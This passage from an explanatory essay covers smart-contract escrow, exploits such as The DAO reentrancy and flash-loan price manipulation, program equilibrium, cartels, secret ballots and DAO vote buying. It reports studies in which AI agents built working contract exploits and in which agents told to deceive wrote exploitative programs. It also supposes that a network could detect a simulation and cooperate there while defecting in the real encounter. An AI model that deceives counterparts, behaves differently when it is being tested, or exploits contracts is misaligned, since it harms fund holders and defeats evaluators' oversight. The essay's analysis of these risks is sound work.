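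Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari conclude that honesty is the only stable outcome when both sides reason this way, but they don't list accepting garbage among the buyer's moves. Under their rules, Theo would lose 100 by accepting it and 130 by doing anything else, so Mira would earn as much from sending garbage as from sending the file. If she had to send the file through the contract, the record could show who produced the garbage, but storing large files on a blockchain is expensive.

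The design also depends on the parties acting in their own financial interest. A spiteful buyer who never answers gives up 30 and makes the seller 130 worse off, a risk the paper describes in general terms. A matching hash proves that Theo received the file he expected, but not that the machine part will work.

Escrow is even harder for physical goods, because a contract can't check them by computing a hash. *Extracting functional programs from Coq, in Coq* (2021) describes an escrow for such goods in which each side deposits twice the price. Its designers used proof-checking software to show that the code pays out correctly if both sides follow the procedure to the end. The buyer can still receive the goods and not report it.

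### Errors run as faithfully as promises

The DAO was a venture capital fund that existed as a contract on Ethereum. Its investors could vote on projects or withdraw their share. The withdrawal code paid an investor before it reduced the investor's recorded balance. In June 2016 an attacker used a program that requested another withdrawal each time it received a payment. Every computer in the network ran the contract's code correctly, and the contract kept paying because the record still showed the full balance. The attacker took more than four million ether, Ethereum's currency, then worth about $60 million.

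The fund's terms gave the code priority over any description of it in English. Someone claiming to be the attacker argued in an anonymous letter that the withdrawals were therefore legitimate. Most of Ethereum's users disagreed, and in July they adopted new software that moved the money to a contract from which investors could reclaim it. A minority kept the old record, and Ethereum split into two currencies (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023, *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains*). People can therefore override a smart contract if enough of the network agrees. A trader in Theo's position, unlike investors who had lost $60 million, could not bring that about.

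Mathematical proof can catch many mismatches between what a contract's code does and what its specification says, but it takes so much work that most contracts go without it. It also can't supply a rule for a case nobody thought of. If Theo has an accident and can't answer, the contract keeps both his money and Mira's. Mira could add a deadline after which silence counts as acceptance, but that would let her send garbage while Theo is in hospital and still collect the price. A judge can ask why someone missed a deadline, but a programmer has to anticipate the reasons when writing the contract.

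Contracts also need facts from outside the blockchain, such as whether a ship has docked or a harvest has failed. A source that supplies these facts is called an oracle, and whoever controls it controls the money. Even a price can be unreliable when a contract takes it from another contract. In an example with invented numbers:

1. An automatic exchange holds 100 tokens and $100. It keeps the product of the two numbers constant and quotes their ratio, $1, as the price.
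2. An attacker borrows $900 and buys 90 tokens. The exchange now holds 10 tokens and $1,000, so it quotes $100.
3. He pledges 20 tokens to a lending contract that relies on this quote and lends half the value of any pledge. It lends him $1,000.
4. He sells his other 70 tokens back for $875, repays the $900 and keeps $975. The lending contract is left with tokens worth about $31.

An attacker who manipulates prices doesn't need his own money, because some contracts offer "flash loans", which the borrower takes out and repays within a single transaction. Lenders can protect themselves by averaging prices over time or over several exchanges. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) classifies 541 real attacks on contracts since 2020 and attributes 23% to price manipulation, 32% to accounting errors and 9% to the kind of flaw that ruined The DAO.

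### AI agents that find the flaws

In a December 2025 study published by the AI developer Anthropic, Xiao, Killian and colleagues tested ten AI models on 405 contracts that thieves had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Together, the models produced working attacks on 207 of the contracts in simulated copies of the blockchains, taking $550.1 million in simulated funds.

Some of this may have been memory, since the original thefts were public. On contracts that thieves exploited after the models' training data ended, three models together still succeeded in 19 of 34 cases, worth up to $4.6 million. Two contracts accounted for 92% of that value. The researchers also ran two models on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Each model found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total, and one of the models cost $3,476 to run. Four days after the discovery, an attacker independently used one of the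 flaws.

OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes a test built from 117 serious smart contract flaws, most of which auditors had found in public competitions. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% at exploiting them, compared with 33.3% for GPT-5, released about six months earlier. The security firm OpenZeppelin (2026) reviewed the data and found that at least four of the flaws labelled as severe could not be exploited in practice.

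Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, tested agents on 22 thefts that happened after the release of every model they used. The best agent detected 65% of the flaws, but none of 110 attempts at a complete attack succeeded. These agents had to obtain the tokens for each attack themselves, while Xiao and colleagues gave their agents a large simulated balance.

a16z crypto's *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?*, by a venture capital firm that invests in the industry, shows how easily such tests can mislead. An agent succeeded in 10 of 20 past cases of price manipulation, but it had looked up the real attacks in the public record. Once the researchers blocked this, it succeeded in two, according to MPost's *When AI Agent Finds The Bug But Can’t Break The System*.

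The best agent Huang and colleagues had tested by June 2026 used GPT-5.5. It took $57.4 million in simulated funds from 200 contracts, at a cost of $2.39 per contract. Many of the thefts were old enough that the model's training data could have included accounts of them. The agent scored 43.7% on attacks but 23.4% on repairs. None of these tests included Claude Mythos Preview. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) call that model's ability to develop exploits a step-change over earlier models.

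Criminals may already be using such tools. Thieves stole almost $600 million in two attacks in April 2026. Investigators think AI helped the thieves choose targets and design the attacks, but they infer this from how sophisticated the attacks were and have no direct proof, according to Bloomberg's *AI-hacking threat pushes $130 billion crypto sector to the brink*.

Developers can run the same agents on their code before they publish it, which gives defenders a head start. But an agent in 2028 may find a flaw that one in 2026 missed, and a contract that nobody can change will still contain it. Of the 541 contracts in Huang and colleagues' collection, 388 had no mechanism for replacing the code.

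### One contract that undoes another

The analysis of Mira and Theo's escrow assumed they could make only the moves the escrow offers. On a blockchain, either of them can also publish a second contract to act on their behalf. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach (2021) show in *Game theory on the blockchain* that such contracts can make otherwise empty threats credible. They add that publishing first is never a disadvantage, since a player can always publish a contract that commits them to nothing.

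*Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) applies this to the two-deposit escrow. Suppose Mira publishes a contract that sends the right file only if Theo has bound himself to complain about it, and otherwise sends a wrong one.

- If Theo refuses, he receives a wrong file, proves it and gets his money back, so he ends up with 0.
- If he obeys, he receives the right file, makes a false complaint and loses his deposit, which leaves him with 150 − 100 − 30 = 20.

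He therefore obeys and ends up 30 worse off than in an honest sale. Mira's contract doesn't need to analyze his, because it can check that he has published an exact copy of a contract she wrote.

Mira gets 100 either way, so she has a reason to attack only if she prefers to see Theo lose, as Landis and Schwartzbach assume. This threat also fails if the deposit is larger than the 50 that Theo gains from an honest sale, though a threat to send garbage works with much larger deposits. The attack also requires that Theo can bind himself too, because otherwise he will accept the file once he has it. Mira can extract an unbreakable promise from him only because he is able to make one. Patell and Guest have a similar worry about states that could be coerced into binding commitments.

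Schwartzbach's 2021 escrow design resists the attack. The buyer pays in the price and the seller delivers. If the buyer complains, he adds a deposit, and the seller can either give up or add a deposit of her own and contest the complaint. An oracle then decides the dispute, and the winner receives the price and their own deposit. Suppose the price and each deposit are 100, the goods are worth 150 to Theo, the buyer, and the oracle is wrong one time in ten. If Mira, the seller, refused to deliver unless Theo complained falsely, and he obeyed, she would contest the complaint and expect 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80, which is less than the 100 she gets from an honest sale. Theo would expect 150 − 0.9 × 200 = −30. If he refused and received nothing, he could complain and lose at most 0.1 × 200 = 20 on average. So Mira has no reason to make the threat, and Theo has no reason to give in.

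Many blockchains auction the limited space in each new block of transactions, and these auctions are also vulnerable. In their paper on side contracts, Landis and Schwartzbach show that, under certain conditions, one bidder could use a contract to get a place for almost nothing and force the others into a lottery for the remaining places. The bidders as a group would gain, while the operators who sell the space would lose income.

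Landis and Schwartzbach (2024), in *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments*, describe a similar attack on currency exchanges, in which the operator of the next block charges a monopoly price by threatening to undercut any later operator that doesn't charge even more. They don't think anyone could carry it out on current blockchains, partly because these support only a limited set of instructions. But designers can't easily rule out such attacks, because checking a game for immunity is computationally intractable in general when it has more than two players.

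### Escrow for people who avoid courts

A contract that replaces the go-between is also useful to criminals, who can't take their disputes to court. A thief and a client normally have good reason to fear that the other will cheat, and this mistrust protects their victims. In 2016 the computer scientists Ari Juels, Ahmed Kosba and Elaine Shi described "criminal smart contracts" that could pay for leaked secrets, stolen cryptographic keys and some physical crimes. Similar contracts could buy votes.

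Smart contracts can also help people deceive others. Most users can't read code, so they rely on the author's description of it. For 116 of the 541 contracts that Huang and colleagues studied, the public record held only machine code, which even experts find hard to read.

### Courts, upgrade keys and AI arbitrators

Some authors keep the power to repair their contracts. Users send their instructions to a permanent contract, which passes them on to a second contract that the holder of a secret key can replace. The holder can then fix an error like The DAO's, but can also install a version that takes everyone's money, so users have to trust a person again. Authors can reduce this risk by requiring several keyholders to approve a change and by imposing a waiting period. The wait gives users time to withdraw their money before a change they distrust takes effect, but it also delays urgent repairs.

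Courts can consider what the parties intended. In 2017 a fault on Quoine, a Singapore currency exchange, led its software to carry out trades at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades and the trader sued. Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled for the trader in 2020, after considering what the trader's programmer had known and intended when writing the trading software. But a court needs somebody to summon, and Xiao and colleagues could find no way to contact whoever wrote one of the flawed contracts they discovered. They say this is common on blockchains.

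An AI arbitrator could be faster and cheaper, and could settle questions that checking a hash can't, such as whether a design matches its description. It would serve as the oracle in an escrow like Schwartzbach's, in which a party who acts dishonestly loses at least x(1 − 2γ), where x is the price and γ is the oracle's error rate. With a price of 100, the minimum loss is 80 if the arbitrator is wrong 10% of the time and 20 if it is wrong 40% of the time. Because cheating still loses money at the higher error rate, even a mediocre arbitrator might seem good enough.

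The formula assumes that errors are random, but a party who can mislead the arbitrator chooses when it errs. If many contracts used the same model, a seller who found a way to fool it could reuse the trick in every sale. Suppose the model ruled for him in 60% of the cases where he had sent nothing. A buyer who complained would expect to lose 0.6 × 200 = 120, which is more than the 100 he would lose by not complaining.

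## Program equilibrium: cooperating because each can read the other's rule

Mira's threatening contract only had to check whether the contract Theo published was an exact copy of a text she had written. She used this check for extortion, but players can also use it to cooperate.

In a program game, each player submits a computer program instead of choosing a move. Each program takes the other's text as input and outputs a move, and those moves determine the payoffs. If a program never finishes, the rules assign it a default move, such as defection. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither player could do better by submitting a different program while the other's stayed the same. The examples here use a Prisoner's Dilemma played once, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

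### Cooperating only with an exact copy

The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard each described it in the 1980s, as Oesterheld (2022) recounts in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*. Moshe Tennenholtz used it in 2004 when he introduced program equilibrium. The rule isn't circular, because a program can be written to reproduce its own text.

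If both players submit this program, each gets 3. A player who submits anything else meets a defector and gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching.

The weakness is that the texts have to match character for character. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment, which doesn't change what the program does, makes the two versions defect against each other. Two teams that wrote the same rule independently would therefore get 1 each. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, compare a world of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". A program could carry a list of acceptable texts, but the players would have to agree on that list before they could use the tool.

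### Cooperating when there is a proof

A more flexible program would respond to what the other program does, however that program is written. It could run the other program and copy its move, but if the other program does the same, each run starts another and neither ever produces an answer.

Barasz and colleagues avoid this with a program called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If the axioms it reasons from are sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so it can't be exploited.

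It is harder to see what two FairBots do when they meet, because mutual cooperation and mutual defection would each be consistent with their rules. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, settles the question. It applies when a system of axioms can prove, about some statement, that "if this statement has a proof, it is true". The system can then prove the statement itself.

This is harder than it sounds. A proof is supposed to guarantee truth, but a system can't generally prove that its own proofs are reliable. For a false statement such as 0 = 1, the sentence in quotation marks amounts to the claim that the system never proves it. Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent system of this sort can prove that about itself, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that his result is a special case of Löb's theorem.

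For two FairBots, the argument runs as follows.

1. Let S be the statement "both FairBots cooperate".
2. If S had a proof, each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates. Each would then cooperate, so S would be true.
3. Step 2 follows from the text of the two programs, so the axioms can prove it.
4. By Löb's theorem, S therefore has a proof.
5. Each FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.

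The argument still works if the two FairBots use different programming languages, and often if they use different axioms. A real computer can't search for proofs forever, but two FairBots that consider only proofs up to a certain length still cooperate if the limit is high enough.

Small changes to the rule can have the opposite of their intended effect. Suppose a program is more trusting and cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. Two copies of it will both defect, even though two copies cooperate under the more suspicious rule of cooperating only with proof that the other will. If "both defect" had a proof, each copy of the trusting program would find it and defect, which would make the statement true. By Löb's theorem, the statement therefore has a proof, so both copies defect.

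Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) study reversals of this kind in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*. These reversals occur even when each side can see the other's true operating procedures. They list ten open problems and argue that game theory is still poorly equipped for such settings. Computer-checked proofs are especially useful here because intuition is unreliable. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) provides such proofs for programs that can read each other fully or only in part.

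FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, and so gets 3 where it could have got 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against an unconditional defector. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against unconditional cooperators, so a program that is safe from exploitation can still exploit others.

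### Running the other program and copying it

A program can copy the other program's move by simulating it if the chain of simulations is sure to end. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that ensures this with a random draw. With a small probability ε, it cooperates immediately. Otherwise, it runs the other program with its own text as input and copies the resulting move.

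Suppose both players submit this program with ε = 1/4. Each run has a one in four chance of cooperating unprompted, which ends the chain, so each player's program starts three further runs on average. The last run cooperates, the run before it copies that move, and so on back to the start. Both players therefore always cooperate.

Would a player gain by submitting something else? A program that always defects earns 5 when the ε program cooperates unprompted, and 1 when the ε program simulates it and copies the defection. Its average is

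5ε + 1 × (1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε.

This is no more than the 3 from cooperation as long as ε ≤ 1/2.

Occasional defection is harder to deter. Suppose a rival program defects with probability q each time it runs. The real run and the simulated run draw separate random numbers, so the ε program may copy a cooperative simulation and then meet a real defection. For small q, the rival gains 2 (5 instead of 3) about q of the time. It loses 3 (0 instead of 3) when the simulated run defects but the real one doesn't, which happens about (1 − ε)q of the time. Its exact average payoff is

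3 − (1 − 3ε)q − (1 − ε)q².

If ε ≤ 1/3, any chance of defecting lowers this below 3, so cooperating is the best reply. If ε = 0.4, a program that always defects earns only 2.6, but one that defects one time in six earns about 3.02, a small gain that still breaks the equilibrium. Oesterheld's 2022 note gives a limit of 2/3 on ε for a game in which defecting against a cooperator earns 4 instead of 5.

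A smaller ε leaves more room for error but takes more computing. At ε = 1/100, each program starts 99 further runs on average. The method resembles tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, except that here the computer simulates the earlier rounds.

Oesterheld also proves that FairBot and the ε program cooperate with each other, so developers don't all have to use the same method. PrudentBot also cooperates with both if its author relaxes its test slightly, to accept programs that punish defectors with high probability rather than certainty. It needs this change because the ε program cooperates with an unconditional defector with probability ε. The exact-copy program still defects against all three.

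With three players, the ε program has to simulate two others. At ε = 1/4, each run would start 1.5 new runs on average, so the number of runs could grow without end. Simulating just one of the others, picked at random, doesn't always work either. If the simulated player defects, the program can't determine whether that player defected unprovoked or was punishing the third, so it can't determine which of them to punish.

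In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers, which fixes how deep the simulations go. Each program can then simulate all of them at shallower depths and find which defected first. They also prove that, without the shared list, simulation can't reach every outcome that comparing the programs' texts can.

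### Equilibria that rest on threats

Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem much like the one Kalai and colleagues later proved for commitment devices. Program equilibria can produce any average payoffs the players could reach by moving independently, as long as each player gets at least as much as it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. Lopsided outcomes can therefore be stable here too.

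For example, suppose A submits a program that cooperates half the time if B's program matches a particular text, and always defects otherwise. B submits that text, which cooperates if A's program is the one just described and defects otherwise. A then averages 4 and B averages 1.5. Neither can gain by switching programs, because the other's program would then defect and the one who switched would get at most 1. This outcome is as stable as one in which both get 3.

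The problem is worse if the game includes a destructive move. Suppose each player could also burn the other's crops, which leaves the victim with −10 and the arsonist with −2. A's program can now threaten to burn B's crops unless B always cooperates while A always defects. If B gives in, A gets 5 and B gets 0, although B could have secured 1 in the original game. Like FairBot's cooperation, the threat is credible because the other side can read the program and knows it will run as written.

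B can resist if A doesn't know B's program in advance. If B submits the ε program with ε = 1/4, A's extortionate program always defects against it and earns 2 on average, less than the 3 A could have had. But if A has already published the extortionate program and can't withdraw it, B's best reply is to give in, so program games also have a race to commit first.

### When simulating the other side helps, and when it hurts

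*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) examines games in which one player can simulate another. Simulation helps most when distrust is the only obstacle to cooperation. In an example with invented numbers, Ines can invest 10 through Pavel's program, which turns it into 30 and then either returns 15 to her or keeps everything. If she can't examine the program, Pavel does best to submit one that keeps the money, so she doesn't invest and neither gains. If she can run it beforehand for free, he does best to submit an honest one, so she invests and gains 5, and he gains 15.

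Suppose instead that each simulation costs her 1. If Pavel always submitted the honest program, she would skip the simulation to save the fee, and he could then cheat. In the stable outcome, he submits the honest program 90% of the time, and she simulates his program half the time and invests without checking the other half. She gains 3.5 on average and he still gains 15, so both prefer this to having no simulation.

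Simulation can also leave both sides worse off. A buyer who can run a seller's agent on one offer after another will find the lowest price it accepts, and a seller who expects this may not try to sell.

How easily a program can be manipulated depends on what it responds to. Publishing FairBot doesn't help a manipulator, because only a proof can change its move. But an agent that reads messages and weighs appeals is as vulnerable as an AI judge, because a manipulator with a copy can practice on it in private.

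### Language models that read programs

All this theory assumes that programs can work out what other programs will do, but early attempts went badly. Glass (2026) reports in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* that programs in an open 2013 tournament received each other's source code before playing a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the top three finishers ignored the code and played randomly.

Language models read code much better. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) asked models whether each of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, taken from the Axelrod library, would cooperate in all of ten rounds against a player that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and replaced the strategies' descriptive names. It was right 84% of the time when they also replaced every other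 name in the code with a meaningless string, so it wasn't relying mainly on labels. Models made more mistakes on programs that use random numbers.

The question they asked is easier than the one a cautious player needs to answer. Tit for tat and an unconditional cooperator both pass this test, although only tit for tat punishes defection. Also, nobody wrote these strategies to fool a reader. If two well-meaning agents each read the other correctly 88% of the time and defected when they misread, both would cooperate in only about 77% of their meetings.

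Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on one model, Kimi K2, write programs that played against each other. In each of ten stages, an agent saw the opponent's previous program and wrote a new one, which played ten rounds. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. The games were the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players collect coins on a grid, including coins that belong to the other player.

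Agents told to deceive wrote the most programs that tried to exploit a weakness, and they were the only ones that often used feints, but they did not substantially outperform their opponents. The honest agents instead defended themselves with programs that neutralised the opponent's tricks, and they lost only moderately to the other types.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. The agents read each other's code most in the first stage and later relied mainly on how earlier games had gone. Because each program played ten rounds, simple reciprocal strategies worked without any code-reading. In a simulation where the more successful types spread, the population could settle on either honest agents or deceivers in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while plain payoff-maximisers took over in the Coin Game. All the agents used the same model, so the study doesn't show what happens when a strong deceiver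 faces a weaker reader.

Predicting what an agent will do by reading its code is close to a social-cognitive skill. The same ability lets an agent recognise a conditional cooperator and find an opponent's weak point. Tennenholtz's exact-copy program and FairBot don't need this ability, so they do better on the first of the three tests, whether building the tool makes anyone better at manipulating.

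### Strategies written in plain English

In Glass's August 2026 study, each player is a short document instead of a program. It states in ordinary language when the player would share 60 units of money and when it would keep them all. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, read both players' documents and decided what the holder of the money should do. Glass paired each of the nine strategies with every strategy, including itself, which gave 81 decisions.

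This is a dictator game rather than a Prisoner's Dilemma, because the recipient has no move. Each extra unit of money adds less to a player's score than the one before, so a holder who shares loses about a fifth as much as the recipient gains.

| Strategy | When it shares | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | If the recipient would share with it | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition | With cooperative strategies, but not with ones that share with everyone | 59.0 |
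| Chivalry | If the recipient would share with an unconditional sharer | 57.7 |
| Generous | Always | 48.1 |
| Selfish | Never | 40.4 |

The four strategies not shown were also conditional, and scored between 52.9 and 56.3. The result depends on which nine strategies took part and on how they were scored. If extra money were worth the same however much a player already had, sharing would create no gain, and Glass notes that cooperation would lose its advantage.

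Chivalry and the cooperation coalition both reward cooperators and punish the selfish strategy, but they take from each other. The coalition punishes unconditional sharers because they help defectors, and Chivalry punishes anyone who takes from unconditional sharers. Kokotajlo's two AI systems, which define bullying differently, go to war for a similar reason. Letting each side read the other's principles doesn't resolve these conflicts, because each side understands them and objects to them.

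Two Mirrors pose the same puzzle as two FairBots, since mutual sharing and mutual taking are both consistent with "I will share if you would", but here no theorem settles which outcome occurs. The judge chose sharing, reasoning that reciprocal strategies are cooperative in spirit. That is a sensible reading, but it makes the outcome depend on the judge's inclination as well as on what the players wrote.

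Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, agreed with the judge on 97.5% and 96.3% of the decisions. They differed only on borderline cases, such as whether a given strategy counts as overly generous. Glass warns that a judge may misread a cooperative document as an exploitative one. Under this scoring, a strategy that is denied a share because of a misreading loses about five times what it would save by keeping the money once. Ordinary language has an advantage over text comparison, because rewording a strategy need not destroy cooperation. But all nine documents stated their rules openly and the tournament banned secret handshakes, so the study doesn't test what an author could achieve with a document that sounds reciprocal but contains a loophole.

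### The published rule and the system that acts

In Glass's tournament, the document a player publishes is the rule the judge applies. Outside such a game, a firm could publish a cooperative program and run a different one. Attestation by a sealed chip can show which code is running, within the limits of the hardware, but not whether that code controls everything that matters. For example, a firm whose attested purchasing program always pays on delivery could still tell its lawyers to dispute the delivery.

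The text of the program may also be unreadable. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network's weights as opaque to other agents. Publishing the weights satisfies the rules of a program game but gives an opponent little information. Two networks that behave alike can have quite different weights, so a rule that compares texts would not recognize them as alike. No general method can decide what every possible program will do, and for a large network it may be impossible in practice to prove anything useful. Without a proof that the network cooperates, FairBot would defect against it, even if the network always cooperated.

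Cooper and colleagues point out that the ε program copes better because it only has to run the other program, not interpret it. But the opponent would need a copy of the weights, which AI developers guard closely, or access to a machine that runs them privately. The network must also be unable to tell a simulation from the real encounter. In theory this is guaranteed, because the program receives the same input both times. In practice, a network might detect a missing tool or an odd date, then cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real encounter, as Volkswagen's cars behaved differently in emissions tests.

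Lin and colleagues propose that agents act through readable code instead. A language model writes a program, other agents' language models read it, and each side revises its own program in response. They report that this worked in several coordination games and in a foraging task on a grid, but players there have little to gain by deceiving each other. Each side has to trust the other's short program, not the network that wrote it, which suits decisions such as when to release a payment or whether to match a price. But a merger or an arms treaty depends on judgements that a short program can't make, and if an AI model made them, the other side would again have to trust weights it can't interpret.

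## Collusion, vote buying and other harms to outsiders

Two cement makers can agree to keep prices high without deceiving or threatening each other. Any tool that helps them keep the agreement, such as a pricing program that both can read, makes their customers worse off. Such a tool can pass both tests about manipulation and still fail the one about other harms.

### When a cartel holds together

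Suppose n firms sell the same product at the same cost. By keeping the price high, they earn 100 a month in total and split it equally. If one firm secretly undercuts the rest, it takes the whole 100 every month until the others find out, k months later. From then on, all the firms sell at cost and earn no profit. Each firm values next month's profit at δ times this month's, where the discount factor δ is between 0 and 1.

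- A loyal firm expects (100/n) × (1 + δ + δ² + …), which equals 100/(n(1 − δ)).
- A cheat expects 100 × (1 + δ + … + δ^(k−1)), which equals 100(1 − δ^k)/(1 − δ).

Loyalty pays at least as well when 1/n ≥ 1 − δ^k, which means

δ^k ≥ 1 − 1/n.

With two firms and δ = 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.5. The left-hand side is about 0.53 for k = 6 and 0.48 for k = 7, so the cartel holds if the firms discover cheating within six months but fails if they need seven. Loyalty is worth 500 to each firm, while cheating is worth about 469 if discovery takes six months and 522 if it takes seven.

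*The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, derives the effects of the number of firms and of the delay separately, and the formula combines them. At δ = 0.9, three firms can sustain a cartel only if they catch a cheat within three months, and ten firms only if they do so within one. Eleven firms can't sustain one even if they catch a cheat after a month. More patient firms have much more time. At δ = 0.99, or an interest rate of about 1% a month, two firms can take up to 68 months and ten firms up to 10.

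Better monitoring therefore stabilises a cartel as it does a treaty, by letting the others respond before cheating becomes worthwhile. It also reduces false alarms. A firm whose sales collapse may not know whether a rival has undercut it or demand has fallen. In a model presented by Ivaldi and colleagues, the cartel has to start a price war in both cases, because otherwise firms could cheat and blame weak demand. If the firms could prove their sales to each other, perhaps with the kind of private computation that the three banks used, they could avoid price wars when nobody has cheated.

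The formula shows when a cartel can last but not whether one will form. Economic theory explains little about how firms settle on a price without talking, and the calculation assumes that no new firm enters the market and undercuts them. It also treats all cartels as equally stable once their members' discount factor is above the threshold. Bruttel's *The critical discount factor as a measure for cartel stability?* reports laboratory evidence for the more intuitive view that cartels with a higher threshold are harder to sustain.

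### The secret ballot as a ban on proof

Suppose a candidate offers a voter $50 for her vote. If she can prove how she voted, he can pay her afterwards. If she can't, she can take the money and vote as she likes, so he has little reason to offer it. A landlord who threatens to evict anyone who votes against him also needs to know how people voted.

Secrecy protects a voter only if she can't prove her vote even when she wants to. A right to keep her vote private wouldn't be enough. If tenants could choose whether to prove their votes, the landlord would ask all of them for proof and treat a refusal as a vote against him, much as car buyers can infer that a silent dealer has a bad car. The secret ballot therefore differs from most of the tools in the preceding sections, which help people by making facts provable.

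Designers of electronic elections had trouble with this because they also wanted voters to be able to check the count. A system might publish every vote in encrypted form. The encryption mixes a random number into each vote, and a voter who knows her number can give it to a buyer, who repeats the encryption and sees that the result matches. Tuinstra and Benaloh (1994), in *Receipt-Free Secret-Ballot Elections*, pointed out that all earlier verifiable voting protocols left voters with some kind of receipt, and that the general protocols for computing a public result from private inputs had the same defect. They presented what they described as the first verifiable protocols without receipts, but other cryptographers later showed that one of their schemes was not receipt-free.

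A receipt-free system has to convince the voter that it recorded her vote correctly without giving her evidence that would convince anyone else. Nina's proof about the coloured balls was similar, since it convinced only Omar. Even a perfect receipt-free system doesn't stop a landlord from ordering his tenants to stay at home on election day, if he can see who votes. It also doesn't stop a voter from filming her screen, unless she votes in a supervised booth.

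### Donations that nobody can prove

In 1998 the law professor Ian Ayres and the economist Jeremy Bulow proposed applying the same idea to political donations. *Should Campaign Donors Be Identified?* (Ayres 2001) describes how their "donation booth" would work.

1. Donors post their money to a trust company that handles the candidate's account and may not talk privately to the campaign.
2. For ten days, a donor can cancel the gift without the candidate knowing.
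3. Every week or two, the trust tells the candidate the total it has received.
4. A donor can ask the trust to confirm that she gave at least $200, but it never confirms a larger sum.
5. Some years after the candidate leaves office, auditors examine the books in public.

A donor can still tell the candidate that she gave $50,000, but someone who gave nothing can make the same claim. Even if a campaign worker watches her post the cheque, she can cancel it the next day. A politician who can't tell who has paid and who has refused will find it harder to sell favours or extort money.

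Ayres concedes that some rich donors would buy their own television advertisements, which candidates would see. He expects these to restore only part of the donors' lost influence, since few people can afford effective advertising and the candidate can't control what it says. Mayer argues in *Answering Ayres* that anonymity would not resolve concerns about corruption. Another objection is that voters would no longer learn who funds whom. Ayres (2006) answers it with a version developed with Bruce Ackerman, in which the public sees every donation at once but each donor has five days to request a secret refund. Voters would have a complete list of the people who had tried to influence a candidate, but the candidate wouldn't know which of them had taken refunds.

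Chile tried a related system under a 2003 law. Donors could make "reserved" gifts through the electoral authority, which pooled each week's gifts and passed them on as a lump sum, according to MercoPress (2013). Valdés Prieto (2022), in *Fortalecer el financiamiento ciudadano de la política*, finds that candidates could still trace gifts until a 2004 reform added a random element. He takes some politicians' attempt to remove that element the following year as a sign of success.

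In the 2005 campaigns, recipients could not infer who had sent at least half of the money given this way, because it arrived among enough other gifts. Most of this money went to presidential candidates and parties. Many candidates for parliament received so few gifts that they could guess the donor. These figures show that donors could hide, but they don't measure corruption. Over the same years, the share of Chileans who thought that candidates generally financed their campaigns illegally rose from 68% to 73%, though there were also scandals over public money. *Financing of elections*, a critical study of the law, argues that giving voters so little information about donors breeds mistrust of institutions. International IDEA's *Must reports from political parties and/or candidates reveal the identity of donors?* lists Chile as allowing anonymity only for small gifts.

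### Buying votes on a blockchain

Members of some organisations, like the investors in The DAO, vote on how to spend money held in a smart contract, and their voting power is usually proportional to the tokens they hold. The votes are usually public, so a vote buyer can check how a seller voted without asking for proof.

Suppose a proposal would move $1 million from the common fund to the person who proposed it. Someone who holds 60% of the tokens would lose $600,000, and her vote decides the matter, so she won't sell it for less. Now suppose instead that 10,000 people hold 0.01% each. Each loses $100 if the proposal passes, but one person's vote almost never changes the result, so each gains by selling it for $5. The proposer needs 5,001 votes and pays about $25,000 for them. He deceives nobody, and the sellers lose $95 each, while those who refused to sell lose $100.

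In *DAO Decentralization*, Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2023) prove in a more general model that the risk of systematic bribery grows as control of a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) spreads more widely. A briber then has to reach many people, which calls for automation. Austgen and colleagues expect that confidential vote-buying cartels could eventually automate this bribery, but they don't consider them a current threat because a few large holders still dominate most DAOs.

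Open markets in votes already exist. In April 2025 someone paid about $10,000 for control of votes worth about $6.5 million in Arbitrum, one of these organisations, according to CryptoSlate's *User spends $10k to control $6.5M in votes on Arbitrum DAO*. The seller was a service that collects voting rights from token holders. *DAO Discussion*, a post on Arbitrum's forum, warned that such a service might one day hold enough votes to swing any proposal for the highest bidder. The post also argued that the service puts idle votes to use and can show publicly which votes somebody bought. Members discussed disqualifying bought votes, punishing buyers, or leaving the market alone. Disqualification and punishment would work only against purchases that members can see, so they would give buyers a reason to move to confidential channels.

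### Corporate collusion, crime and coups
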